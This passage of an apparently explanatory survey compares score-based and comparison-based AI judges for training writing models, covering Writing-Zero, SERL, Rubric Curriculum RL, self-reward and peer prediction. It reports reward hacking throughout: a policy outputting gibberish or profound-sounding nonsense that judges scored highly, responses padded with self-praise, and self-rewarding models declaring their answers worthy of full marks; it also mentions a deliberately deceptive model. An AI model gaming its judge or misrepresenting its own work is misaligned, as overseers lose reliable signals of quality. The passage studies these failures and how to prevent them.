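| Trained from Writing-SFT | Scores | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Writing-R1, trained from Writing-SFT | Comparisons | 8.68 | 3.93 |

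The highest of the six WritingBench scores, 8.87, belongs to a model that produced gibberish. *Writing-Zero* reports largely unreadable responses early in that model's training and strikes the score through as a probable result of reward hacking. The creative-writing experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* first added a penalty for dialogue that sounds profound but consists of contradictions and tautologies, and later added one for garbled text. A judge that rewards profound-sounding nonsense is harder to catch than one that rewards garbled text, because a casual reader may not notice the nonsense either.

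Self-praise took up 22% of the score-trained model's average response, compared with 4.5% for Writing-Zero. Its mean length was 417 for the score-trained model and 58 for Writing-Zero. Even without these passages, the score-trained model's responses were about 18% longer. The prompt can also address this problem directly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the policy to write only the story, with no notes or commentary.

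Comparison training didn't entirely remove the habit of adding commentary to the requested writing. Asked for a farewell card to a cat of 15 years, the score-trained version of Writing-SFT wrote four alternative cards and four notes on their design. The comparison-trained model, Writing-R1, wrote one poem but followed it with five notes. When the request was for a text message comforting a friend after a breakup, using food as a metaphor, the score-trained model added an analysis of its metaphors, while Writing-R1 wrote only the message.

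WritingBench also rated the score-trained model higher in the second pair, by 8.77 to 8.68. Gibberish can't explain that result, since the team reported none there. Alibaba's evaluator still rated the comparison-trained model higher, but by 0.24 points instead of 1.01. Training on comparisons seems to have helped most where training on scores went badly wrong.

People judged only the second pair. Over 166 prompts, they preferred Writing-R1 to its starting model 47 times, preferred the starting model 13 times and called 106 ties, which is good evidence that the training helped. Against the score-trained model, Writing-R1 won 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven among the 46 decided cases would occur about 18% of the time, so the human evaluation doesn't show whether comparisons worked better than scores.

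### A less accurate judge and a better writer

According to Alibaba's own evaluator, training with the comparing judge produced better writing than training with the scalar model, even though the comparing judge agreed with people less often. Before training, Alibaba tested both judges on pairs of texts that people had already compared. On 1,036 pairs from cultural and creative writing, the comparing judge agreed with the human choice 57.5% of the time and the scalar model 64.7%. On 831 pairs of everyday texts, such as messages and social media posts, the comparing judge agreed 54.8% of the time and the scalar model 62.8%.

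Training data helps explain the difference in accuracy. The scalar model learned from all 200,000 preferences, whereas the comparing judge learned from about 10,000 and its training stopped early. Taking eight votes per pair raised the comparing judge's accuracy on creative writing only slightly, to 59.2%.

That still doesn't explain the better writing. Under the rule from Motwani and colleagues in the previous section, the gain from a small update depends on how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%. The comparing judge exceeds it by 7.5 percentage points and the scalar model by 14.7, so if nothing else differed, the scalar model should have improved the policy about twice as fast.

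The rule assumes that the judge stays as accurate on the policy's new outputs as it was on the test pairs. Those pairs contain ordinary responses, presumably with little gibberish and few long passages of self-praise. If the scalar model gives such text high scores, its accuracy falls below one half once the policy starts producing it, and further training makes the writing worse. A judge that is right 57.5% of the time can keep improving the policy for longer if its errors are mostly random. This is the most plausible explanation, but Alibaba didn't test it directly by measuring either judge's accuracy on outputs from late in training.

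It is less clear why the comparing judge would resist exploitation. Writing a critique may force it to consider whether the response does what the user asked. Comparison may also remove the advantage of self-praise when all 16 outputs praise themselves. *UniCreative* (2026), which uses a similar judge, argues that comparing also reduces the bias towards wordy text. But in tests by Tripathi and colleagues, superficial rewrites misled comparing judges more often than scoring ones.

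### What else changed

Besides replacing scores with comparisons, *Writing-Zero* used a judge that wrote out its reasoning, unlike the scalar model. It also changed the algorithm from GRPO to BRPO, which limits every advantage to +1 or −1 and discards lopsided groups. Either change could have prevented the collapse into gibberish. Running BRPO with the scalar model would have helped separate these explanations. This would work because BRPO only uses which of two scores is higher.

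The evaluation has weaknesses too. Alibaba's evaluator was a *held-out judge*, meaning that it played no part in training the writing models. But it was trained on human preferences about the same 211 requests that were later used to rank those models. Alibaba had collected those preferences, so the evaluator may favour the same qualities as the comparing judge. It did give the gibberish model a low rating, even though it is a scalar reward model itself, and the team describes its correlation with human judgments as strong.

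Nearly all the data was Chinese, so English writing might give a different result. The comparing judge transferred well to other material. Although trained only on Chinese writing, it judged 87.4% of the pairs correctly in RewardBench, an English test of chat, reasoning and safety. The scalar model did better, at 92.9%.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Writing-RL*. They started from a 7-billion-parameter writing model that scored 83.71 out of 100 on WritingBench. Training it on an AI judge's scores raised this to 84.50, and training it on comparisons raised it to 86.98. Repeated evaluations varied by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points. In the comparison run, the judge compared the trained model's text with one by Qwen-Plus, a stronger model, and gave it 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. They always put the trained model's text second, because judges tend to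 favour the text they see first.

The scoring judge didn't see a reference text, so the advantage of training on comparisons might have come from having a good example. This is less likely because the trained policy still reached 86.80 when the starting model wrote the references itself. When the references were the best available texts for each request, the score fell to 82.51, below where training began. The policy rarely won against these texts, so it had few positive rewards to learn from.

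Lei and colleagues also tried both PPO and GRPO with their full method, which replaces each reference with a stronger one once the policy has beaten it. The average over three benchmarks was 84.49 with PPO and 84.51 with GRPO. This suggests that the choice of algorithm may matter less than the reward, though they didn't test BRPO. Their evidence that comparisons work better than scores rests on WritingBench, the benchmark that had rewarded gibberish in Alibaba's experiment. They also had people judge responses to 100 requests. The trained models won more often, but they were compared only with models that had just had supervised training.

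*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the Writing-Zero researchers, stops training the judge. It argues that a trained judge picks up shortcuts from its data, which the policy can then exploit, and may lose some of its general ability to evaluate. Instead, an unmodified 235-billion-parameter model is prompted to list the differences between two responses and write weighted criteria based on them. The judge compares the responses on each criterion, giving a verdict from −2 to 2, and a program calculates the weighted average. The method keeps BRPO's random reference but uses a graded reward instead of +1 or −1.

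Jia and colleagues kept the starting model, data and training settings fixed and changed only the reward. With a scalar reward model, the trained policy averaged 68.4 on five general benchmarks. With their rubric method, it averaged 69.4 when the judge scored each response alone and 71.3 when the judge compared responses. Both versions of the rubric method used the same principles and a judge that reasons, so the 1.9-point difference is good evidence that comparison itself helps. More than half of the difference came from a test of how well the policy judges other texts, where the score rose from 49.4 to 54.4. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, the score fell slightly, from 81.6 to 81.2. The benchmarks mostly cover following instructions, judging and factual knowledge, so they provide little evidence of whether the policy writes better.

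### A judge for stories

Another Alibaba team used the trained-judge approach for fiction. For *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasoning that the screenwriters hadn't written down. The team kept about 1,400 examples in which Gemini reached the screenwriters' verdict whichever continuation came first, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter judge on them. It then used GRPO to train the judge on the harder pairs from the screenwriters and on extra pairs where several AI models agreed.

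The comparing judge matched the screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, and even a 7-billion-parameter version reached 64.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 62.0%, Gemini 60.0%, and a scalar reward model the same size as the main judge 54.1%. In *Writing-Zero*, by contrast, the scalar model was more accurate than the comparing judge.

Li and colleagues then trained a 72-billion-parameter story writer. They used the random-reference method, but gave the reference a reward of 0 instead of −1, which removes one source of the offset in BRPO. Human annotators compared the resulting stories on 300 new prompts:

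| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained with the scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The second opponent also lacked a training change that gives more weight to mistakes made with high confidence and successes made with low confidence. When Li and colleagues added this change to the score-trained model, so that only the judge differed, the comparison-trained model had a win rate of 62.7% against it.

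This is the strongest human evidence that a comparing judge can train a better writer, but it is weaker evidence against scoring in general. The scalar model was right only about 54% of the time, when chance is 50%, and a better one might have trained a much stronger opponent. Alibaba's earlier scalar model was right on 64.7% of its own test pairs, though the two tests aren't directly comparable.

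The four experiments found effects in the same direction, except in the WritingBench results for Alibaba's first models. They aren't fully independent, since Alibaba researchers took part in all four. Li and colleagues got the better writer by training with the more accurate judge, but *Writing-Zero* got it with the less accurate one. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs therefore isn't enough to predict whether training with it will produce the better writer.

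### Where scores also work

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) trained its model on scores, with no comparisons. (The model is unrelated to Alibaba's Writing-R1.) To write a rubric for each request, an AI model proposes 15 to 20 aspects of quality, merges them into five to eight, and describes what each range of marks requires. An untrained 32-billion-parameter judge then scores every output against the rubric, and the reward is the points earned divided by the maximum. The writing model also sees the rubric, both in training and when it answers a new request.

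On WritingBench, with scores from 0 to 1, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863 and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 0.713 to 0.871. Four human experts, who didn't know which model had written which response, also gave higher scores. Their average rating rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one.

Supervised training with rubrics had already brought the smaller model to 0.816, so reinforcement learning on the judge's scores added only 0.047 of the total gain of 0.182. The quality of the rubrics mattered more, as the final score was only 0.766 when the AI model wrote each rubric in a single step. On a second benchmark, HelloBench, the smaller model improved from 0.641 to 0.700 overall but fell from 0.736 to 0.685 on summaries.

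A much smaller scoring judge can also be useful. In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues trained PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model, to predict human-style ratings from 1 to 5. In one of their examples, the prompt was for a 66-word appeal to save a television series. A person rated a 688-word response 1 and a 58-word response 4. PrefBERT also scored the shorter response higher, at 0.82 against 0.45, while a general reward model scored it lower, at 0.22 against 0.37.

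A 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on PrefBERT's scores got higher ratings from GPT-4 than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family without that training. Training on ROUGE, the word-overlap score, left models worse than before. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues trained the same model on comparisons, so their results show that scores can work, but not whether they work as well as comparisons. PrefBERT also uses a reference answer to score each output, so its scores are partly comparisons.

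## Can a model learn from its own judgments without gaming them?

Most of the judges described so far learned from human preferences or were larger than the models they trained. A model can also judge its own outputs, which requires neither people nor a stronger model. This can improve its writing only if it can recognise outputs better than those it usually produces. The model is likely to miss the same flaws when judging as when writing, and training may then reinforce them.

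### Recognising better writing than the model produces

The *generation-verification gap* is the extent to which a model can pick out better outputs than it typically produces. Motwani and colleagues define it with two averages. G is the average quality of a single output, on a scale from 0 to 1. For V_N, the model writes N outputs for each prompt and picks the one it ranks highest, and V_N is the average quality of its picks. The gap is

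V_N − G

and a model has one if this difference is positive for some N. Suppose a model writes four stories with qualities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their average is 0.45, so a model that always picks the best story has a gap of 0.15, and one that picks at random has no gap.

Motwani and colleagues used judgments from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a proxy for quality. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every pair and selected the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared this story with five others that were not in the selection. The selected stories won more than half the time even at N = 2, and won more often as N grew. Their advantage was larger with the 8-billion-parameter version at every N.

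This experiment only measures how closely a small model's preferences match GPT-5.2's. If both models prefer ornate prose, the selected stories will win more often even if readers don't enjoy them more.

It is still a better test than comparing a model's accuracy at writing with its accuracy at judging. In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a sentence using a given set of concepts, such as a dog, a frisbee, catching and throwing. The models then answered yes or no to whether each sentence used the concepts correctly. The smallest model wrote correct sentences 27% of the time and judged sentences correctly 42% of the time. The figures were 39% and 54% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and 60% and 66% for one with 11 billion.

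Judging was more accurate at every size, but it was a yes-or-no question, and when only 27% of the sentences are correct, a judge that always answers "no" is right 73% of the time. Only the largest model did better than the best fixed answer. Using these judgments to decide when to try again raised accuracy from 50.7% to 57.2% on one set of logic puzzles but lowered it from 13.7% to 10.6% on a task about tracking shuffled objects.

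When the model chooses between two outputs, the gap is a product:

gap = μ × ν

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two outputs, and ν is how far the judge's accuracy exceeds one half. The earlier example of 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) was a simple case. In the full version, ν weights each pair by its difference in quality, so mistakes on very unequal pairs lower ν the most.

Say half of all pairs differ by 0.1 and the judge is right on 90% of them, while the other half differ by 0.5 and the judge is right on only 30%. It is right 60% of the time overall. The gap is

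0.5 × 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.03

and training on its choices would make the writing worse. This is another reason why a judge's accuracy on a set of test pairs doesn't predict how well it trains a writer.

Training can also close an initial gap. The policy's outputs may become so alike that μ falls to zero, or the judge may no longer detect the remaining differences, in which case ν falls to zero. Reward hacking makes ν negative because the policy has found outputs that the judge wrongly prefers.

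### The first self-rewarding models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) introduced a simple version of self-judging. The model scores its own outputs, and the scores are used to form pairs of better and worse outputs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a direct alignment method, then trains the model on these pairs, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. This method doesn't train the model to judge better, which *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added by having the model also judge its own judgments.

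Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding both began with supervised examples that taught the model to follow instructions and evaluate answers. Ou and colleagues left these out when they reran the methods, so that every method they tested would learn without outside help. They trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to general questions with GPT-4-Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long, was 52.37% before training, 51.29% after Self-Rewarding and 54.73% after Meta-Rewarding. These results suggest that a model's scores of its own work are a weak signal when it hasn't been taught to judge, though they don't show the original methods at their best.

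### Training the writer and the judge together

Ou and colleagues' own method, SERL, replaces the scores with comparisons and trains a single model in both roles. Each output's reward as writing is its group win rate, as described earlier. Each comparison also earns a reward of its own:

judge's reward = sign(win rate of the chosen output − win rate of the rejected output)

This is +1 if the comparison agrees with the overall ranking, −1 if it contradicts the ranking, and 0 if the two outputs are tied.

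In the earlier table of four summaries, A and B won two comparisons each, and C and D won one each. The judgments that A beats C, B beats C and B beats D agree with this ranking and earn +1. The judgment that D beats A contradicts it and earns −1. The other two earn 0 because they compare tied summaries. GRPO's formula turns the rewards of +1, −1 and 0 into advantages of +0.89, −1.79 and −0.45, respectively. Training therefore makes the judge less likely to prefer D to A. If the judge reverses that judgment, the circle disappears and the summaries rank in the order A, B, C, D, with no ties.

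The reward doesn't depend on whether D really was worse than A. If a good judge reversed all its verdicts, the ranking would reverse too, and each verdict would agree with the new ranking exactly as well as it had with the old one. The judge would therefore earn the same rewards, apart from an adjustment for length.

A judge that ranks summaries by how many bullet points they contain never contradicts itself, so it earns +1 every time there is no tie. Equal rewards make all its advantages zero, so training doesn't correct it, while the writer learns to add bullet points. If a judge only leans towards bullet points, training strengthens that preference, because its occasional verdicts for a plain summary usually go against the ranking and earn −1. The reward reinforces whatever opinion the judge already holds most often, which improves the judge if that opinion is usually right and otherwise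 makes it worse. A developer can avoid the problem by training the judge on a question with a known answer, such as which player in a game is the spy.

One of Ou and colleagues' tests produced a consistent mistake of this kind. SERL normally shows the judge each pair of outputs in both orders. When the team showed only one order, the judge developed a preference for whichever output came second. The judge is rewarded for consistent rankings, and always choosing the second output can produce a perfectly consistent ranking if each pair appears in only one order. With both orders, that habit gives every output the same number of wins, and the judge gets no reward. The length-controlled win rate was 54.01% with one order and 59.90% with both.

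Training the judge helped by the same measure. Without the judge's reward, the win rate was 54.50%. When the model learned only to judge, the win rate was 51.47%, slightly below the untrained model's, so better judging alone didn't produce better answers.

### SERL's length rule and results

Because judges tend to prefer longer text, SERL ignores a comparison if the winner's length isn't within 20% of the loser's. In the remaining comparisons, a win counts as

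length of loser / length of winner

A 110-token summary that beats a 100-token one gets 0.91 of a win, while the shorter one would get 1.10 for winning. A summary far longer than the rest of its group has no valid comparisons and gets no reward. Average summary length stayed around 600 tokens with the length rule, but passed 1,000 within a few rounds of training when Ou and colleagues removed it. However, the rule only compares outputs within a group, so it won't prevent the whole group from getting slightly longer at each step.

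On AlpacaEval 2.0, SERL raised Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 52.37% to 59.90%. The ordinary win rate rose from 55.07% to 69.88%, although the average length of an answer fell slightly, from 3,100 to 3,017. For summaries of news articles and continuations of stories, GPT-4o compared SERL's outputs with those of other models, seeing each pair in both orders:

| Opponent | SERL's win rate, summaries | Average lengths, SERL : opponent | SERL's win rate, stories | Average lengths, SERL : opponent |
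|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 62.8% | 1,190 : 1,066 | 61.5% | 1,654 : 1,369 |
| Self-Rewarding | 59.5% | 1,190 : 922 | 55.2% | 1,654 : 1,887 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 59.2% | 1,190 : 1,441 | 56.7% | 1,654 : 2,189 |
| Online-DPO | 55.2% | 1,190 : 1,797 | 50.5% | 1,654 : 1,767 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.7% | 1,190 : 1,109 | 46.7% | 1,654 : 1,506 |

Some of SERL's advantage over the starting model may come from length, since SERL's summaries were 12% longer and its stories 21% longer. But length can't explain all of these results, because SERL also beat models that wrote much more.

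The Online-DPO model also compared pairs of its own fresh outputs and trained on the winners, but it had no separate reward for judging. It did about as well as SERL on stories, so for fiction, most of the gain may come from comparing fresh outputs and little from training the judge. Ou and colleagues' direct test suggests otherwise, because SERL without the judge's reward won only 44.7% of story comparisons against the full method.

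GPT-4o's judgments of fiction are also questionable. It chose the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's stories 81.3% of the time over those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model of 2024. Ou and colleagues checked some of the summary results with GPT-4 Turbo and got similar verdicts, but that model is also from OpenAI, so it may share GPT-4o's preferences.

The average gain across the three tasks reached 10.3 points after 48 training steps. Such a short run gives little evidence of whether a jointly trained writer and judge would keep improving or later start to reinforce each other's mistakes.

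### Freezing the judge and changing the criteria

Motwani and colleagues trained a model for 1,300 steps with Rubric Curriculum RL, in which the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model. Freezing the judge keeps it from drifting along with the model being trained, but also makes it easier to exploit, because its weaknesses never change. The method therefore keeps changing the judge's criteria.

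The curriculum has 13 criteria for fiction. Training starts with one, whether a story fulfils the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps, beginning with plot, character and tension and ending with originality. The judge compares the stories on each active criterion separately. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

From step 300, there are four criteria. Tension has a weight of 1/2, and the other three have 1/6 each. Suppose a story competes with seven others and wins five comparisons on fulfilling the prompt, four on plot, three on character and six on tension. Its reward is

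(1/2)(6/7) + (1/6)(5/7 + 4/7 + 3/7) = 5/7

or 0.71. With equal weights, it would be 0.64. Once all 13 criteria are active, each older one has a weight of only 1/24, and a group of eight stories needs 28 × 13 = 364 comparisons.

Comparing stories on one criterion at a time gives the policy a clearer signal about what to improve. An overall verdict on 13 criteria may favor the story with the weaker plot because its dialogue or pacing is better. Motwani and colleagues calculate that, for closely matched stories, a verdict that weights all 13 criteria equally carries about 1/169 as much information about plot as a comparison on plot alone. This assumes that the judge is equally sensitive to differences in both cases. The narrower question may well also be easier for a small model, which would increase the advantage.

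The team chose the 100-step interval after training models on one criterion each for 200 steps. The models kept improving on their own criterion, but an outside judge's ratings of their stories' overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. This is the same over-optimisation that OpenAI saw in 2020, but with a single criterion. Adding a new criterion at the peak changes the target before quality declines much.

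### Does changing the criteria prevent a plateau?

For comparison, Motwani and colleagues trained a model on absolute scores from a fixed rubric, a method called Rubrics as Rewards. The training score rose almost to its maximum. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories by two models, the win rate against the starting model levelled off within a few hundred steps, fluctuating between 55% and 65%. Rubric Curriculum RL kept improving past step 1,000 and reached about 75% by step 1,300. These results are averages over five training runs.

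In the main results, the win rates were 73.9% with the curriculum and 57.5% with the fixed rubric. Each FictionBench evaluation uses 20 prompts and two stories per model per prompt, and GPT-5.2 judges all 40 pairs seven times. The repeats reduce randomness in the verdicts but don't add stories. With 40 independent pairs, a win rate of 74% has a standard error of about seven points, so the five-run curves are better evidence.

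The curriculum-trained model also won 71.4% of comparisons against the fixed-rubric model. It won 27.9% against Qwen3-14B, which is more than three times its size, while the starting model won 1.8%.

On another creative-writing benchmark, three AI judges from different companies all preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's, with win rates of 69.3% (GPT-5.2), 65.4% (DeepSeek V3.2) and 59.2% (Claude 4.5 Opus). But when Claude scored the stories one at a time, the trained model averaged 40.0 out of 100, slightly below the starting model's 40.8. The measured improvement therefore depends a good deal on the judge and on whether it compares stories or scores them individually.

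The human evaluation is stronger evidence. Three professional annotators with creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories by the trained model and the starting model, shown in random order without saying which model wrote which. They preferred the trained model's story overall 70.5% of the time. The trained model's lowest result was for coherence, at 61.5%. All three annotators agreed on 70.8% of the overall verdicts, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. They showed no significant tendency to prefer the trained model's longer stories.

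This is good evidence that a model can improve its fiction by learning from its own judgments. It also removes much of the doubt about using GPT-5.2 to measure the generation-verification gap, since people liked the results too. But the annotators didn't compare the curriculum with the fixed rubric, so the evidence that the curriculum works better comes entirely from AI judges.

The gains also grew with model size, as expected from the measurements of the gap. Win rates against the starting model rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion.

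### Variety in the outputs

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs more alike, which reduces μ in the formula for the gap. Motwani and colleagues tracked this with *entropy*, a measure of how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. At the end of training, entropy was 93% of its starting value with the curriculum and 73% with the fixed rubric. When they kept the comparisons but removed the curriculum, entropy fell to 83% within 300 steps.

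The curriculum-trained model's stories also became less repetitive. On a measure of repeated word sequences, the starting model scored 11.5, the fixed-rubric model 13.6 and the curriculum-trained model 7.5. Some of the fixed-rubric model's stories contained stray symbols or foreign-language fragments. A policy with very little entropy gives the judge almost nothing to choose between, but higher entropy doesn't guarantee variety in quality, since a policy can vary its wording while telling equally good or bad stories.

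### Which part of the method matters?

Rubric Curriculum RL differs from the fixed-rubric method in two ways, by using comparisons and by adding the criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues tested the changes separately on fiction and on HealthBench, a benchmark of conversations about health. For HealthBench, they wrote 13 general criteria and added one every 50 steps:

| Judge's task | Criteria | FictionBench win rate | HealthBench gain |
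|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | All at once | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Scores | Added gradually | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Comparisons | All at once | 69.6% | Not reported |
| Comparisons | Added gradually | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparisons account for most of the improvement in fiction, while gradual criteria account for most of it on HealthBench. This is probably because health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to score consistently, so a judge gains less from seeing a second answer.

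The full method gained 25.4% on the part of HealthBench whose marking criteria several doctors had validated. Training with a separate rubric for each question gained 10.5%, and the fixed rubric gained 7.5%. However, the team derived its general criteria partly from HealthBench's rubrics, so the model may have learned some of what the benchmark rewards as well as how to give better advice.

The evidence for the curriculum in fiction is less clear than the long training curves suggest. The difference between 69.6% and 73.9% is within the noise of one evaluation. On another benchmark, which scores stories on general craft and on how well they include ten required elements, comparisons without the curriculum scored 82.0 and the full method scored 80.9. Still, entropy fell faster without the curriculum, which is a reason to think that training would stall sooner without it.

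The order of the criteria seems to matter little. Three random orders had FictionBench win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, all at least as high as the win rate for the order the team chose for teaching reasons. Removing the extra weight on the newest criterion also made little difference, with a win rate of 72.1%.

Adding a KL penalty had a much larger effect. The win rate fell to 50.5%, so the model was no better than before training. SERL has no KL penalty either. The penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, which may also prevent the changes that training is meant to produce. Without it, self-judging has to rely on other protections against reward hacking, such as changing criteria or a length limit.

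### A model that chooses its own reward

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) removed nearly all such protections. Zhong used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter chat model, for 600 steps. Most of the 2,400 prompts were about the model itself, including questions about consciousness and AI risk, and others posed moral dilemmas. The model gave each of its answers a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. In half of the 60 runs, Zhong only asked the model for a reward, and in the other half also told it that it was in training and could use the reward to shape itself.

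All 60 runs used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one type wrote like a Party loyalist, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. When asked who they were, some named another company's model, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Before training, the model had always identified itself correctly and denied having feelings. Many trained models answered yes to almost any question, so their claims to be conscious aren't informative. Some models also learned to praise their own answers, for example by describing an answer as a complete draft that deserved full marks.

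When the experiment asked the model to rate its own answer, it rewarded the model for giving a valid number, not directly for giving a high one. But answers that persuaded the model to rate them highly became more likely, and each update changed both the writer and the judge because they were the same model.

The starting ratings provided little information to guide this process. In a test before training, only 71 of 248 replies gave a single number, and 42 of those numbers were 9s. GRPO usually divides by the ratings' standard deviation, which magnifies the few differences when nearly all the ratings are the same. A chance difference in one rating can therefore change what the model learns, and the updated model then rates the next answers. Small differences between runs could grow this way, though Zhong didn't isolate the cause.

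Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project. It differs from Rubric Curriculum RL in model size, prompt type and how it uses scores, and it has no criteria or frozen judge, so it can't show which of these differences caused the divergence. It does show that a self-chosen reward can be stable enough to train on and still have no fixed relation to quality, because 60 different results can't all be what the starting model considered a good answer.

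### Would other models make better judges?

A larger judge isn't necessarily much better than a self-judge. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on its own judgments did nearly as well as the same model trained on judgments from models with 7, 8 or 30 billion parameters. The tests mostly covered medical and scientific questions, where a judge can look for specific content, so the result may not extend to fiction.

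A self-judge could also favour its own style. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models trained to have different characters scored the same stories differently, but gave only slightly higher scores to stories from their own character or model family. Such favouritism matters less during training, because every output in a GRPO group comes from the same policy. A fault that neither the writer nor the judge can detect is more serious, and a model from another family might detect it.

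A panel of judges can be more accurate than a single judge. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Verga and colleagues that combines the votes of several smaller models from different families. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. By the rule for small updates, this raises the expected gain by almost half but takes three times as many judgments. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than one judge. If each judge is right only 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is less accurate than one judge, at 35.2%.

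*Who judges the judges?* points out that combining the votes also hides how much the judges disagreed. When the vote is split, developers could give the comparison less weight or ask a stronger judge. Verga and colleagues built their panel to evaluate models, though, so their work isn't evidence about training.

*Co-RL* (Li, 2026) trained several models with separate weights at the same time on each other's judgments, with each model's rewards based on its peers' outputs. Groups that mixed model families and sizes made fewer shared errors, kept more variety in their outputs and were less likely to collapse. Average gains on seven text benchmarks ranged from 3.0% to 8.6%, with no answer key in training. These were reasoning tasks, where independent agreement on an answer is some evidence that it is correct, but this may not carry over to tasks like story writing because two good stories have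 no reason to be alike.

### Rewarding informative agreement

*Peer prediction* offers a way to reward agreement without paying models to repeat the obvious. Economists developed it to get honest reports from people when nobody can check the truth. In the version by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, several models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, then reads a second model's answer and estimates again. The second model's reward is

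log P(first model's answer | second model's answer) − log P(first model's answer)

If reading the second answer raises the expert's probability from 10% to 40%, the reward is log 4, or 1.39. If it raises the probability from 90% to 95%, the reward is only 0.05. A safe remark that everyone makes therefore earns little.

Under certain assumptions, no model can expect to gain by answering dishonestly if the others are honest, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward on average. The basic proof requires the models to share the same beliefs about which answers are likely. A second proof allows their beliefs to differ within limits, provided there are enough models and experts from the same population, but it guarantees only that the gain from dishonesty is small. Neither proof shows that training will reach the honest equilibrium.

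Qiu and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. They ranked answers by their peer-prediction rewards, then trained the model with DPO on pairs of high- and low-reward answers. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even with an expert of only 135 million parameters. It worked better than training on an AI judge's scores, whether the judge was the same size as the expert or had 7 billion parameters. A weak judge can give a persuasive lie a high score, but the lie still helps the expert less in predicting the other models' answers.

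*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar quantity in mathematics. Three small models from different families answered in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the reference. The method measured how much each earlier answer helped the model that wrote it predict the reference, and updated that model less when its answer was already informative. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of problems.

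The update is hard to interpret. It makes a model's own answer more likely, especially when that answer is less useful for predicting the reference. Feng and colleagues describe this as moving the model towards the group's answer, but the loss doesn't obviously do that. The models had seen their peers' earlier answers before writing, which may be how useful information got into the training text. The average generation-verification gap shrank by 26% to 40%, which is consistent with models learning to produce what they could already recognise. Further rounds of training brought diminishing gains.

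It is less clear what peer prediction would reward in fiction. A model can answer a factual question honestly by reporting what it believes, but a request for a story has no equivalent honest answer. One story can help predict another because both use the same unusual character name or end on a moral. An original story may not help predict any of the others, and so may receive very little reward.

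Motwani and colleagues tried something close to this in their fiction experiments. They gave a story a bonus if showing it to the model as an example made the other stories for the same prompt easier to predict. They tested this bonus only in combination with a novelty bonus, which rewarded stories whose internal representations differed from the rest of the group. With both bonuses, the FictionBench win rate was 66.0%, compared with 73.9% for the ordinary method and 60.0% with the novelty bonus alone. On the benchmark with ten required story elements, using both bonuses raised the score from 80.9 to 82.3. A story that helps predict the others may therefore include more of what the prompt demands without being the one GPT-5.2 picks as better.

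## How does a hidden-role game turn quality into a checkable result?

A judge rewarded for agreeing with itself, as in SERL, can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. SpyRL, a method from Wang and colleagues, instead gives the judge a question with a known answer. Five players, all copies of the model in training, do the same writing task. One player, the *spy*, gets a damaged copy of the input, while the other four, the *civilians*, get the full input. The players then read the five outputs and vote on who the spy is. The program running the game chose the spy, so it can mark each vote right or wrong.

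Players earn more as writers when they attract fewer votes. The method assumes that missing information makes an output worse, and that players can therefore avoid suspicion by writing well.

### Hiding a fact and asking about it

SpyRL is one case of a general recipe that Wang and colleagues call *reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards*, or RLSVR. It has four steps:

1. A program picks an input and a hidden fact, and records the fact. The fact might be which of several inputs the program has damaged, or which passage it has withheld.
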